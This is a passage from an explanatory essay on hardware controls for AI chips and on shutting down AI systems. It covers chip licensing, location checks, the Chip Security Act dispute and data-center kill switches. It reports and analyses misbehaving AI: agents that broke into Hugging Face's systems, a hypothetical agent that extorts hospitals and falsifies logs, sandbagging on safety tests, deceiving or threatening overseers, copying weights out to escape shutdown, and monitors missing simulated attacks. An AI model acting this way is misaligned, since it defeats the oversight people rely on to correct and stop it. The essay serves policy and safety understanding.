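These ideas came from policy institutes. In January 2024, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense policy institute in Washington, each published a report on hardware-enabled mechanisms. The RAND report's title refers to technical solutions that would exempt chips from export controls, so part of the appeal was commercial. A chip with the right safeguards might be safe to sell in more countries.

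The flexHEG documents from that August treated the subject more like an engineering program. The memo graded most components between 2 and 6 on the technology readiness scale that engineers use, and called for all of them to reach at least 7. It invited funders to copy its text into their own calls for proposals, and teams interested in designing or building parts of the system to send a page or two about themselves.

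The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) helped pay for the next step by commissioning the 2025 flexHEG reports. Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who wrote the 2024 interim report with two others, worked at ARIA, and Dalrymple had come up with the original concept. The agency's support is therefore weak evidence of what outside engineers thought of the idea.

A workshop in the same month brought in some of those engineers and led to the May 2025 paper by O'Gara and colleagues. Six of the paper's ten authors were academics who specialize in hardware security. The others included Gabriel Kulp, who had led the RAND report, and James Petrie, who worked on the flexHEG and off-switch papers. The policy side of the field was evidently still small, since the same few people kept reappearing.

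O'Gara and colleagues point out that the work reverses a usual assumption of chip security. Engineers normally protect a chip's user from outsiders who want to steal data or take control, but here the attacker may be the user, who has physical access to the chip. This problem is interesting to hardware-security researchers whatever they think about AI.

The paper turns each policy proposal into a list of research questions. These include how a chip's owner can replace a broken part without setting off the tamper alarm, how an issuer can manage licenses for hundreds of thousands of chips, and whether location checks can work in a data center whose operator has deliberately disconnected it from the internet. The paper treats who should issue the licenses as mainly a policy question, so an engineer could contribute without taking a position on the most contentious part of the proposal.

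Hardware engineers had studied some of the underlying techniques long before anyone applied them to AI. Rajaraman and colleagues cite a 1993 cryptography paper on using reply times to calculate the maximum distance to a device, and a paper from the 2014 Design Automation Conference on verifying a device through physical variations in its processor.

More recent work has appeared in both machine learning and engineering venues. Tee and Happel's fingerprinting study was on the program of ICML, a machine learning conference, and Petrie and colleagues thank Happel in their 2025 report, so he was not new to the subject. The Texas A&M work is better evidence that the subject has spread. It builds on PowerCATS, a system for locating and disabling chips through the power line, which a team with some of the same members published in the engineering journal *IEEE Access* in 2026.

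The Texas A&M engineers adopted the mechanism for a different reason. The full title of *5G CATS* refers to "Trafficking of Semiconductor Devices", and its introduction describes smuggling cases and the national security implications of AI rather than AI systems that escape control. In the trade press, Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* similarly attributes the growing interest to export controls, smuggling and counterfeiting. Even CNAS (2025) recommended location software mainly so that owners could prove their chips weren't in China.

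O'Gara and colleagues discuss loss of control among their reasons for developing these mechanisms, and Petrie and colleagues call it potentially one of the most severe risks from advanced AI. By the time chip engineers were designing radios and measuring delays, the problem had been reframed as chip theft. That may have helped the research, because engineers can work on GPU smuggling without first accepting an argument about superintelligence.

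### What a chip can reveal about alignment

None of these mechanisms can detect a model's goals. A chip performs arithmetic, and that arithmetic may look the same whether the model's goal is to help its users or to deceive them when it gets the chance. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip can't observe malicious intent. If someone uses a model to search for flaws in a computer system, the hardware can't detect whether that person plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. For now, many safety properties of advanced models are also too vague for a device to check automatically.

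FlexHEG might provide some indirect evidence. Developers could use it to prove that they had trained a model to follow a published set of principles, but this wouldn't show what the model had learned. The device could also run safety tests during training and stop the training if the model became too capable. Petrie and colleagues warn that a developer might train a model to do badly on such tests, and consider this a very difficult problem. A misaligned model might also underperform without being trained to.

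The mechanisms are more useful for controllability. Like a circuit breaker, a license or an off-switch works without the model's cooperation, but someone has to decide when to use it. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, a chip measures an agent's computing against a budget and enforces a fixed cap, while people decide whether to grant another license. They have to judge whether the agent caused harm, a judgment the proposal calls "the part hardware cannot produce".

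The flexHEG function most useful against loss of control may be weight encryption, which its designers discuss mainly as protection against theft and misuse. The guarantee processor could encrypt a model's weights so that they work only on approved devices. An AI system that copied itself to an unapproved computer couldn't run there unless it also obtained the keys or broke the enclosure's security. Licensing would also make escape harder, because an escaped system would need chips with unused allowances. Neither measure would do much about a system that stayed on chips its developer was entitled to use.

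## The backdoor objection to chip controls

A license or an off-switch lets someone other than a chip's owner decide whether the chip works. AI safety researchers want such a control because it would work without the cooperation of the owner or of a model running on the chip. Chip companies object because a control that works without the owner's consent is also useful to any criminal or hostile government that gets hold of it.

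The best-known statement of the objection is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which David Reber, the company's chief security officer, wrote in August 2025. Daniel Castro, in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, had made the commercial half of the case in March 2024 for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute. Put together, the argument is:

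1. A built-in control that lets an outsider disable a chip is a vulnerability, even if a government asked for it.
2. Attackers will find it, and one success could affect every chip that has it.
3. Customers, especially foreign ones, will not trust chips that someone else can switch off.
4. A law requiring such controls would therefore make computing less secure and cost American chipmakers sales.

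The claims about security and sales need separate treatment, because a control could be perfectly secure and still put buyers off.

### Whether attackers would get in

Reber compares the proposed controls to Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018 and that let one program read another's data. Governments and companies hurried to fix those flaws, and he sees no sense in a law that makes companies add one on purpose. He also argues that a switch that lets an outsider stop a GPU would build in a single point of failure, contrary to "defense in depth", the practice of layering safeguards so that no single failure can bring down a system.

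The comparison with Spectre is a little unfair, because Spectre was an accidental flaw with no safeguard in place, whereas a licensing scheme would check a cryptographic signature. Chipmakers also already run a similar risk when they sign firmware, since a thief with the signing key could produce an update that ruined the chips of everyone who installed it. But operators choose when to install an update and can test it on a few machines first, which they couldn't do with a shutdown order sent straight to the chip. Reber is right that a shutdown mechanism adds a risk, and the damage could be enormous if one key controlled every chip.

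He is less convincing about who would suffer. He lists CT scanners, air traffic radar, casino machines and game consoles among the machines with Nvidia GPUs, but a rule limited to data center AI chips would not affect most of these. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says supporters claim the Chip Security Act, the bill at the center of the dispute, is limited in this way. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the bill would also cover some high-end consumer GPUs.

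### Whether buyers would stay away

Castro was answering the RAND and CNAS reports of January 2024, which had proposed that chips stop working without a renewed license. He imagines Nvidia selling 10,000 GPUs to a company in India, which resells them to a Chinese firm. Nvidia or the US government could then make the chips useless by refusing new licenses. Castro objects to this intended use of the mechanism because every honest buyer in India would have to trust Washington never to disable their chips too.

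He pointed out that American officials had themselves been alarmed that China might remotely disable cranes in US ports or cars on US roads. He was milder about another RAND idea, limiting which chips can exchange data with one another, which he called narrower and less controversial.

Castro had little direct evidence of how customers would behave. CSIS draws a comparison with the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because its software gives the United States some control over it. But cost was also a reason, and countries buying fighters have more suppliers to choose from than buyers of advanced AI chips.

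Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Some US car lenders do install devices that stop a car from starting when the borrower misses payments, and people accept them because they need the car. Buyers of AI chips may be in much the same position. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at a server company with a base in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that new export rules would slow business with honest customers, but said that if promising to use Nvidia's tracking software would help get chips approved, "by all means, we're going to do it".

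That willingness may last only as long as buyers lack a good alternative. CSIS expects chipmakers in Europe and Israel to present themselves as neutral suppliers if American chips become known for built-in enforcement. The claim about sales is therefore more plausible over ten years than over two.

### The Clipper Chip

According to Reber, the security profession learned all this from bad experience in the 1990s. In 1993 the US government announced the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. The encryption was strong, but the government kept a copy of each chip's key so that police with legal authority could listen in. Two agencies each held half of the key, and neither could use its half alone. The encryption method was classified, so most outside experts couldn't check it.

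Each call carried a block of data that police needed to recover the key to the conversation. The receiving chip checked that the block was genuine, but only with a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed. The user could then make strongly encrypted calls that police could not decrypt. Customers showed little interest in the chip, privacy advocates attacked it, and the government eventually abandoned it.

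Reber writes that researchers found flaws in the Clipper Chip that could let malicious parties tamper with it. But the best-known flaw let the chip's users evade government eavesdropping, and did not let strangers listen to calls. The Clipper Chip is therefore weaker evidence than he suggests that attackers will get in through a backdoor. It better supports the concern that a chip's owner may be able to evade a control meant to restrict them.

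A documented location check has little in common with the Clipper Chip as a security risk. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk, lists three differences. Location checks need only a software update, they can't read what a chip is working on, and companies would run them under a public law instead of a classified program. An intruder who broke into the check might learn roughly where a chip was, or make it appear to be somewhere else, but couldn't shut the chip down. CSIS reports the worry that any software that contacts an outside server gives attackers another way in, which is true but applies equally to the monitoring software Nvidia already offers.

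The two are more alike in how they treat an unwilling owner. Reber made an exception for "optional software features, controlled by the user", such as the function that erases a lost phone. The Action Fund quotes this sentence against Nvidia but leaves out "optional", the most important word, since a check required by law isn't optional. It is also unclear how useful the owner's control would be when the owner may be the smuggler. If owners can turn the check off, enforcement has to rely on noticing that a chip has stopped responding, but CSIS notes that honest operators also keep some chips switched off or disconnected from the internet.

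The Clipper analogy holds much better for remote disabling, and the stakes may be higher. A stolen Clipper key exposed one chip's calls, whereas a stolen master key for shutdown could stop whole data centers. Calling the shutdown function a backdoor is inaccurate if the manufacturer describes it in the manual, because a backdoor is hidden access. Disclosure lets customers decide not to buy the chips and lets researchers look for mistakes, but the master key remains a single point of failure because a thief could still use it.

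Petrie's off-switch has no "off" command to steal, since each chip stops when its license runs out. A thief with the issuer's key could revive stolen chips but couldn't shut down anyone else's. An attacker could stop a legitimate data center only by keeping it from renewing its licenses, possibly for days, or by destroying the issuer's keys. This kind of design, which Reber doesn't discuss, addresses part of his objection, but the data center would still depend on an outside organization to keep running.

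### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, with a companion bill from Republican Senator Tom Cotton, according to FDD Action (2026). Within 180 days of enactment, the act would require advanced AI chips for export to have a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department about credible signs that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with its location verification.

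According to Newsroom America, the draft would let companies comply through site inspections, formal assurances from a company that controls the chips, or signal timing. The backdoor objection doesn't apply to the first two, because they leave the chip unchanged, and it would apply only weakly to signal timing.

The Action Fund says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only establishes that the bill doesn't require them. Under that clause, nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area).

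The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points to another provision, which would have the government assess whether chips need more than location checks. The additional mechanisms could verify what a chip is working on, slow it down or disable it. According to CSIS, the government could make them compulsory within two years. The bill has been through several drafts, and these descriptions may not all fit the same one. A chipmaker could cite the exclusion clause if the Commerce Department ordered it to build a kill switch, but a later Congress could delete the clause.

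Chipmakers had reason to take the possibility seriously. Before introducing the bill, Foster told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. That would be a kill switch in the sense Castro and Reber meant, because the US government would decide which chips could run.

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026 for a different reason, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". An earlier letter from trade associations had said they wanted the technology validated at global scale before any mandate. The Action Fund replied that nobody can validate it at that scale without first deploying it.

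Some of the technical objections CSIS collects are also weak. Critics say smugglers could fool the timing check with added delays or a VPN, which routes traffic through another computer. Either would make the signal take longer and the chip look farther from the landmark server, so neither could make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore. Critics also say that six months is too short because major design changes take two to three years, but a software check needs no new chip design.

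Supporters exaggerate too, in their case about the check's precision. The Action Fund says it can place a chip within about 50 miles. Light takes about half a millisecond to travel that distance and back, so this would require a landmark server close to the chip and almost no delay along the way. CSIS cites plans for 100 to 500 landmarks worldwide. Confirming that a chip isn't in China is much easier, and is what the bill's sponsors mainly want.

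Foster says that in technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. He is sponsoring the bill, so he has an interest in telling this story. Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it, but the company's later actions make his account easy to believe.

### From the H20 to compulsory tracking

Nvidia published Reber's post in both English and Chinese. A week earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulators cited unnamed American AI experts as saying Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. They also referred to US lawmakers' call for compulsory tracking. Nvidia was about to resume H20 sales after a halt that cost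 it roughly $8 billion in expected revenue, according to Tom's Hardware.

The Chinese regulator's summons to Nvidia is the best evidence for the claim that buyers would lose trust, because a proposal in Washington was enough to cause trouble. It is still weak evidence about ordinary customers. The Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and CSIS notes that it had already used American export controls to justify investing in them. The regulator could have summoned Nvidia because it feared backdoors or because it saw a chance to promote domestic chips.

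Later that month, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in shipments of AI servers they thought might end up in China. According to OODA Loop's *Nvidia*, the company replied that it didn't install secret trackers in its products. The episode helps the bill's supporters because if the government can't get location data openly, it may collect it secretly, which damages customers' trust more than a check they can read about before buying.

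In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their GPUs and could indicate which country the GPUs are in. The company confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Customers could choose whether to use the tool, so it fell within Reber's exception.

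Smuggling cases sustained support for the Chip Security Act. On March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In May the Senate passed a separate bill to reward people who report smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). By July senators expected to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill.

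On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in Congress that week. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time. For comparison, the Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

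The new rule contradicts the exception in Reber's post because these customers can no longer refuse Fleet Intelligence, although it is still software and Nvidia has not said that it can disable anything. The commercial reasons for resisting had also weakened, since Nvidia now had less to lose in Beijing and more in Washington. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), by December Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

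In May 2025, Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee he did believe people were smuggling computers containing them. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules. The inquiry is continuing, and the committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear on December 17. Some senators also want to question Nvidia's board.

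Shortly before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, approved adding the three bills to the defense bill. Faisal reports that this was the last approval they needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but as of December 4 it had not passed this one. The version of the Chip Security Act that Faisal describes would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

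### Export controls and AI catastrophe

Almost everyone who argues for the bill in public talks about China. The December hearing was titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants every exported chip tagged so that officials can tell where it goes. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an amended version of the bill, opens with the statement that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide, an aim Nvidia shares.

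*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, supports the bill. So does *The Chip Security Act* (2026), from ASF and GeoComply. GeoComply sells location technology, so it has money at stake, as Nvidia does.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes the same case about smuggling and American competitiveness. It argues that verified chips would let the United States sell more to its allies, and it concludes in its shorter explainer that America's AI advantage depends on controlling its chips. Its parent organization is known for comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but a reader would not guess that from these arguments.

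IAPS stated the connection openly, though. In its 2024 study of location checks, it wrote that they could "unlock new governance mechanisms for regulators" as well as help with export controls. The registry of AI chips that Sastry and colleagues proposed would need much the same information. Someone who fears a catastrophe from AI can sensibly support an export law because it would create the means to check a future agreement to limit training.

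Opponents' most reasonable worry is that tracking is a first step toward further controls. Foster's original plan included disabling chips, the bill provides for a review of further mechanisms, and some supporters have said that they want more than export enforcement. This worry is a reason for chipmakers to want the exclusion clause to be as firm as possible, but it isn't a reason to think location checks are insecure.

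Opponents have mixed motives too. The Action Fund quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to lobby against an earlier export bill, and Huang said he did not recall that. But critics who don't sell chips have raised related objections. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that tracking would burden law-abiding companies while smugglers kept using middlemen and complicated financing. A company's interest in the outcome is a reason to check its argument carefully, but Reber's argument against remote disabling holds up fairly well.

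### What engineers said for themselves

Hardly any of this comes from engineers speaking for themselves. Reber runs security for Nvidia, Castro is a policy analyst, and the Semiconductor Industry Association represents companies. CSIS suggests that the chipmakers' main concern was how foreign governments would see their products, rather than anything technical.

Of the people who have taken a public position, Foster comes closest to being an engineer. He worked as a particle physicist and designed several computer chips before entering politics. He thinks much of the tracking technology is already in Nvidia's products, and independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. If his account of the private meetings is accurate, the Nvidia technical staff who worked on the question also agreed, which would mean they disagreed with the company's trade association.

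The hardware-security academics who worked with O'Gara and colleagues treated chip owners' resistance as a research problem, which suggests that people in the field don't see every chip control as a backdoor.

Readers of Tom's Hardware had mixed reactions to Reber's post. Two congratulated Nvidia, and a third replied that the company was only protecting its own money. Another thought, as Castro did, that such controls would drive away customers in allied countries. One reader suggested that chips should contact Nvidia every few years to renew a free license, with a timing test to show where they were. This was roughly offline licensing with location verification, the kind of control Nvidia was rejecting.

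Standards bodies would give engineers a more formal way to take part. CNAS (2024) recommended that NIST, the US standards agency, develop security standards for AI hardware with industry and groups such as IEEE's committee on AI standards. CSIS, which is much more skeptical of the bill, also wants NIST to review the technology before Congress requires it.

The chip industry opposed chip controls, but by the end of 2026 its largest company, Nvidia, had dropped part of its opposition. Nvidia now imposes location checks on some customers, though in spring 2026 its trade association was still saying that the legal requirement might be infeasible. Nvidia has not withdrawn its objection to remote disabling. Neither Nvidia nor the association rejected the concern about losing control of AI, because the bill did not require them to address it. Reber mentions "the risk of misuse" as the reason people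 propose kill switches, then discusses hackers and customers.

An engineer who takes loss of control very seriously could still agree with the backdoor objection. A switch that stops the world's AI chips would be an obvious target for an AI system able to break into other computers, as Sastry and colleagues recognized when they proposed remote disabling.

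## Switching off an AI system in a facility built never to stop

Refinery engineers usually design equipment to go into a safe state when it loses power. Springs close valves, motors stop, and a separate safety system can halt the whole process if pressure or temperature passes its limit. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a CSET guide for policymakers, uses industrial systems like these to explain what an emergency shutdown is.

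Data center engineers want servers to keep running without interruption when the power fails. Their work also benefits an AI system running there, even if people are trying to stop it.

### Twenty-six minutes a year

A facility that promises 99.995% availability can be down for about 26 minutes a year. The industry commonly associates that figure with the highest of Uptime Institute's four tiers, although Uptime rates a facility's design, not its percentage availability. The figure usually quoted for the tier below, 99.982%, allows about 95 minutes. At 99.995%, a four-hour outage uses up about nine years' allowance.

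Operators achieve this uptime by duplicating whatever might fail, including power supplies, cooling and network connections. Developers who serve a model to customers add more redundancy by running it at several sites. Suppose three sites are each up 99.995% of the time, and any one of them could serve all the customers. If they failed independently, all three would be down together for (0.00005)³ of the time, or about four millionths of a second a year.

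Real sites don't fail independently, because they share software, and one bad update can take down all three at once. Anyone who wants to stop the model quickly needs a common point of failure like this, which reliability engineers work hard to remove.

### What happens when someone cuts the grid power

If a utility disconnects a data center, batteries take over so quickly that the servers keep running. The batteries usually last a few minutes, which is long enough for diesel generators to start and for automatic switches to connect them. Many sites store enough fuel to run the generators for a day or two.

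A diesel generator burns very roughly a quarter of a liter for each kilowatt-hour. The 45-megawatt cluster in the earlier example would need about 11,000 liters an hour, or 270,000 liters a day, about nine tanker loads. Police could turn the tankers away, but the cluster would keep running until its own tanks were empty. Some newer AI campuses also generate much of their own electricity from gas, so losing the grid would affect them even less. A grid cut would probably work best against a cluster used only for training, because a training run can resume from a saved copy and the cluster's owner may have bought less backup power.

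Colgan and colleagues, in their October 2026 white paper for Brown University, cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. In one, in Northern Virginia in July 2024, a fault on a transmission line made the voltage dip several times in a little over a minute. About 60 data centers, together drawing some 1,500 megawatts, switched to their own power and kept running, which suddenly left the grid with too much electricity.

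US officials already ask data centers to leave the grid, because they know the computers will stay on. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An order in October let a power distributor direct its largest customers to backup supplies if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*), but neither measure would have stopped an AI system.

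### The emergency power-off button

Many server rooms have an emergency power-off (EPO) button, usually a large red one under a cover near an exit. Pressing it trips the circuit breakers that feed the room's computers, so the batteries and generators can't keep them running. It also turns off the room's air conditioning.

The emergency power-off button is there to protect firefighters. Cutting a building's main supply does not make a server room safe, because batteries keep the equipment live and the ventilation can spread smoke. Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, which most US states have adopted in some form, therefore calls for a way to disconnect all of a computer room's electronic equipment and its dedicated air conditioning. In exchange, it allows more relaxed wiring, for example under a raised floor. Operators who follow the ordinary wiring rules can omit the button, and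 recent editions let some critical facilities replace it with an approved shutdown procedure and qualified staff who are always available.

Operators often prefer those alternatives because one button bypasses all the redundancy they have paid for. People have pressed it thinking it opened the door, and contractors have knocked it by accident. The buttons therefore have covers and warning signs, and in some rooms an alarm sounds when someone lifts the cover.

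The button lets staff stop an AI system almost at once, and it typically works through dedicated wiring, so there is no software for the system to interfere with. But someone has to be in the building to press it, which is a problem for the "dark", or unstaffed, facilities that operators are moving toward. Pressing it also stops every other computer in the room and wipes whatever was in memory, possibly including evidence of what the AI system was doing. The model's weights survive in storage, so whoever controls the servers can start the model again later.

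### From one request to a whole building

A "kill switch" can mean anything from blocking one user to cutting power to a building. Feldgoise and colleagues divide the possibilities into levels, from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical means to carry out an order and may not be the model's developer. Each level also has precise and blunt options. On the network, for example, an owner could block one address or cut the connections between many.

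The table applies that approach to the main things somebody might stop.

| What stops | Who can usually stop it | What else stops | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, session or account | Developer, or the company using the agent | Very little | The model, for everyone else |
| A model | Developer, wherever it controls the servers | Every product that depends on the model | Copies elsewhere, and programs the model has already started |
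| A chip or server | Data center or cloud operator | Other work on that machine | The same model on other chips |
| A building | Data center operator | All other tenants' computers | The same model at other sites |
| A grid connection | Utility or grid operator | Possibly neighbors on the same line | The whole building, on backup power |

Businesses can already buy the most precise kind of kill switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce product that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it, which presumably depends on the agent having no other credentials.

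The right level depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking internet addresses or restricting access to the model might be enough to stop a criminal misusing a commercial service. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination. Before giving an order, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who can carry out that measure and how to reach them. They would also need a way to check that the measure had worked.

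Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, makes a similar distinction in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall's article for Scientific American. He calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but thinks doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. He also doubts that a company would use a switch it had, because it would lose money and customers.

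OpenAI has tried to address that reluctance by making a pause the default. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company overhauled its response procedure. According to Axios, an AI monitor now alerts staff to dangerous behavior, and they must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Like a refinery's safety system, the rule requires a stop when there is uncertainty. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

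Thirty minutes is a quick response for people, but it may be too slow to stop a model from being copied out of the facility. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer one terabyte of model weights (8 × 10¹² bits) in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes, though the copy would still need somewhere to run.

### Brown University's ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the responses to an out-of-control AI system as a ladder, with the costliest and least precise at the top. They give a reason why each might fail:

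1. The developer, or the company using the system, detects the problem. The system may hide what it is doing.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects it from the network and revokes its credentials. It may have credentials nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may be running on machines the developer doesn't control.
4. The data center operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised.
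5. Authorities make network companies and data center operators cut the connections. Many companies have to act, and one missed route is enough to defeat the attempt.
6. The utility, grid operator or government cuts the grid power. Backup power may keep the building going, or the system may find computing power abroad.

Tests described by Axios have already found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring. Of 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only 8 every time. Anthropic designed the attacks to be difficult, so the results are weak evidence of how often real misbehavior goes unnoticed.

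The paper's main example is deliberately modest. A medium-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a colocation data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and demands payments it calls consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs. The original developer can't turn the agent off because the license gave it no control over the adapted version or the servers it ran on. Colgan and colleagues think officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a catastrophe that threatened the whole country, but would be much less likely to do so in a case like this.

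Cutting the power becomes relevant if the developer is unwilling to act, if the developer is unable to act, if the agent has compromised the systems that people would use to stop it, or if people cannot agree in time that it is justified. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause all four failures by deceiving or threatening the people in charge and falsifying what they see. A reliability engineer might give each failure a one-in-ten chance, multiply, and conclude that all four would coincide once in 10,000 incidents, but that calculation assumes the failures happen by chance.

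### Why the utility can't just disconnect the building

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut the power to a data center quickly. According to the paper, grid rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A utility ordinarily disconnects a customer for not paying or for endangering the electrical system, and a data center with a rogue agent inside might be doing neither.

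If the companies would not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. A judge could order the data center operator to shut down the facility, but the agent might copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power a weak backstop at best. They also complain that current proposals mostly specify who may order a shutdown and neglect how to carry it out.

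This argument is persuasive about the law but may overstate the practical problem. Most data center operators would probably cooperate if federal investigators called with good evidence that a tenant's software was attacking hospitals, and their contracts often let them suspend a tenant for illegal activity. It is harder when the evidence is ambiguous or the tenant is the operator's largest customer.

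The authors' own, more serious caveat is that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on other machines faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay written from the alignment side, describes faster data center shutdown as perhaps "a minor palliative". One of the essay's concerns is that people may not recognize how capable a system has become until it is too late, and a faster switch would not shorten that delay.

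### From SB 1047 to the AI Kill Switch Act

In 2024, California came close to requiring developers to be able to shut down large AI models. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control. It would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

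The bill would have placed duties on infrastructure companies too. Anyone operating a very large computing cluster would have had to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train such a model, assess whether they intended to, and keep records. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down any resources those customers were using to train or run models. The threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations a second, the same as in the 2023 federal order, so these duties would have applied only to the biggest sites.

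Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the federal AI Kill Switch Act nearly two years later, on July 23, 2026. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access and suspend particular accounts. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment but have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down, so companies might have to build the switch before they saw the guidance.

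The federal bill covers models whose training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. It applies to a company only if the company operates such a model, offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. This leaves out an ordinary data center landlord, which doesn't operate its tenants' models. A cloud company might be covered if it sold access to a model itself. SB 1047 would have required the largest infrastructure operators to maintain an off switch themselves, whereas the federal bill relies on the company that offers the model.

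DHS could order a slowdown or shutdown if it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and loss of control. The bill defines loss of control much more broadly than RAND does, requiring only that a model pursue a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that definition could cover many of the agents that continued past a stop condition in Li and colleagues' tests, if they had been in ordinary use.

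But the definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* points out that an exact repeat of the Hugging Face incident, which began in an internal test, would therefore probably not qualify. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left it.

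A company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in over $20 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the fine than by complying. DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene.

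### How the government stopped two models in June

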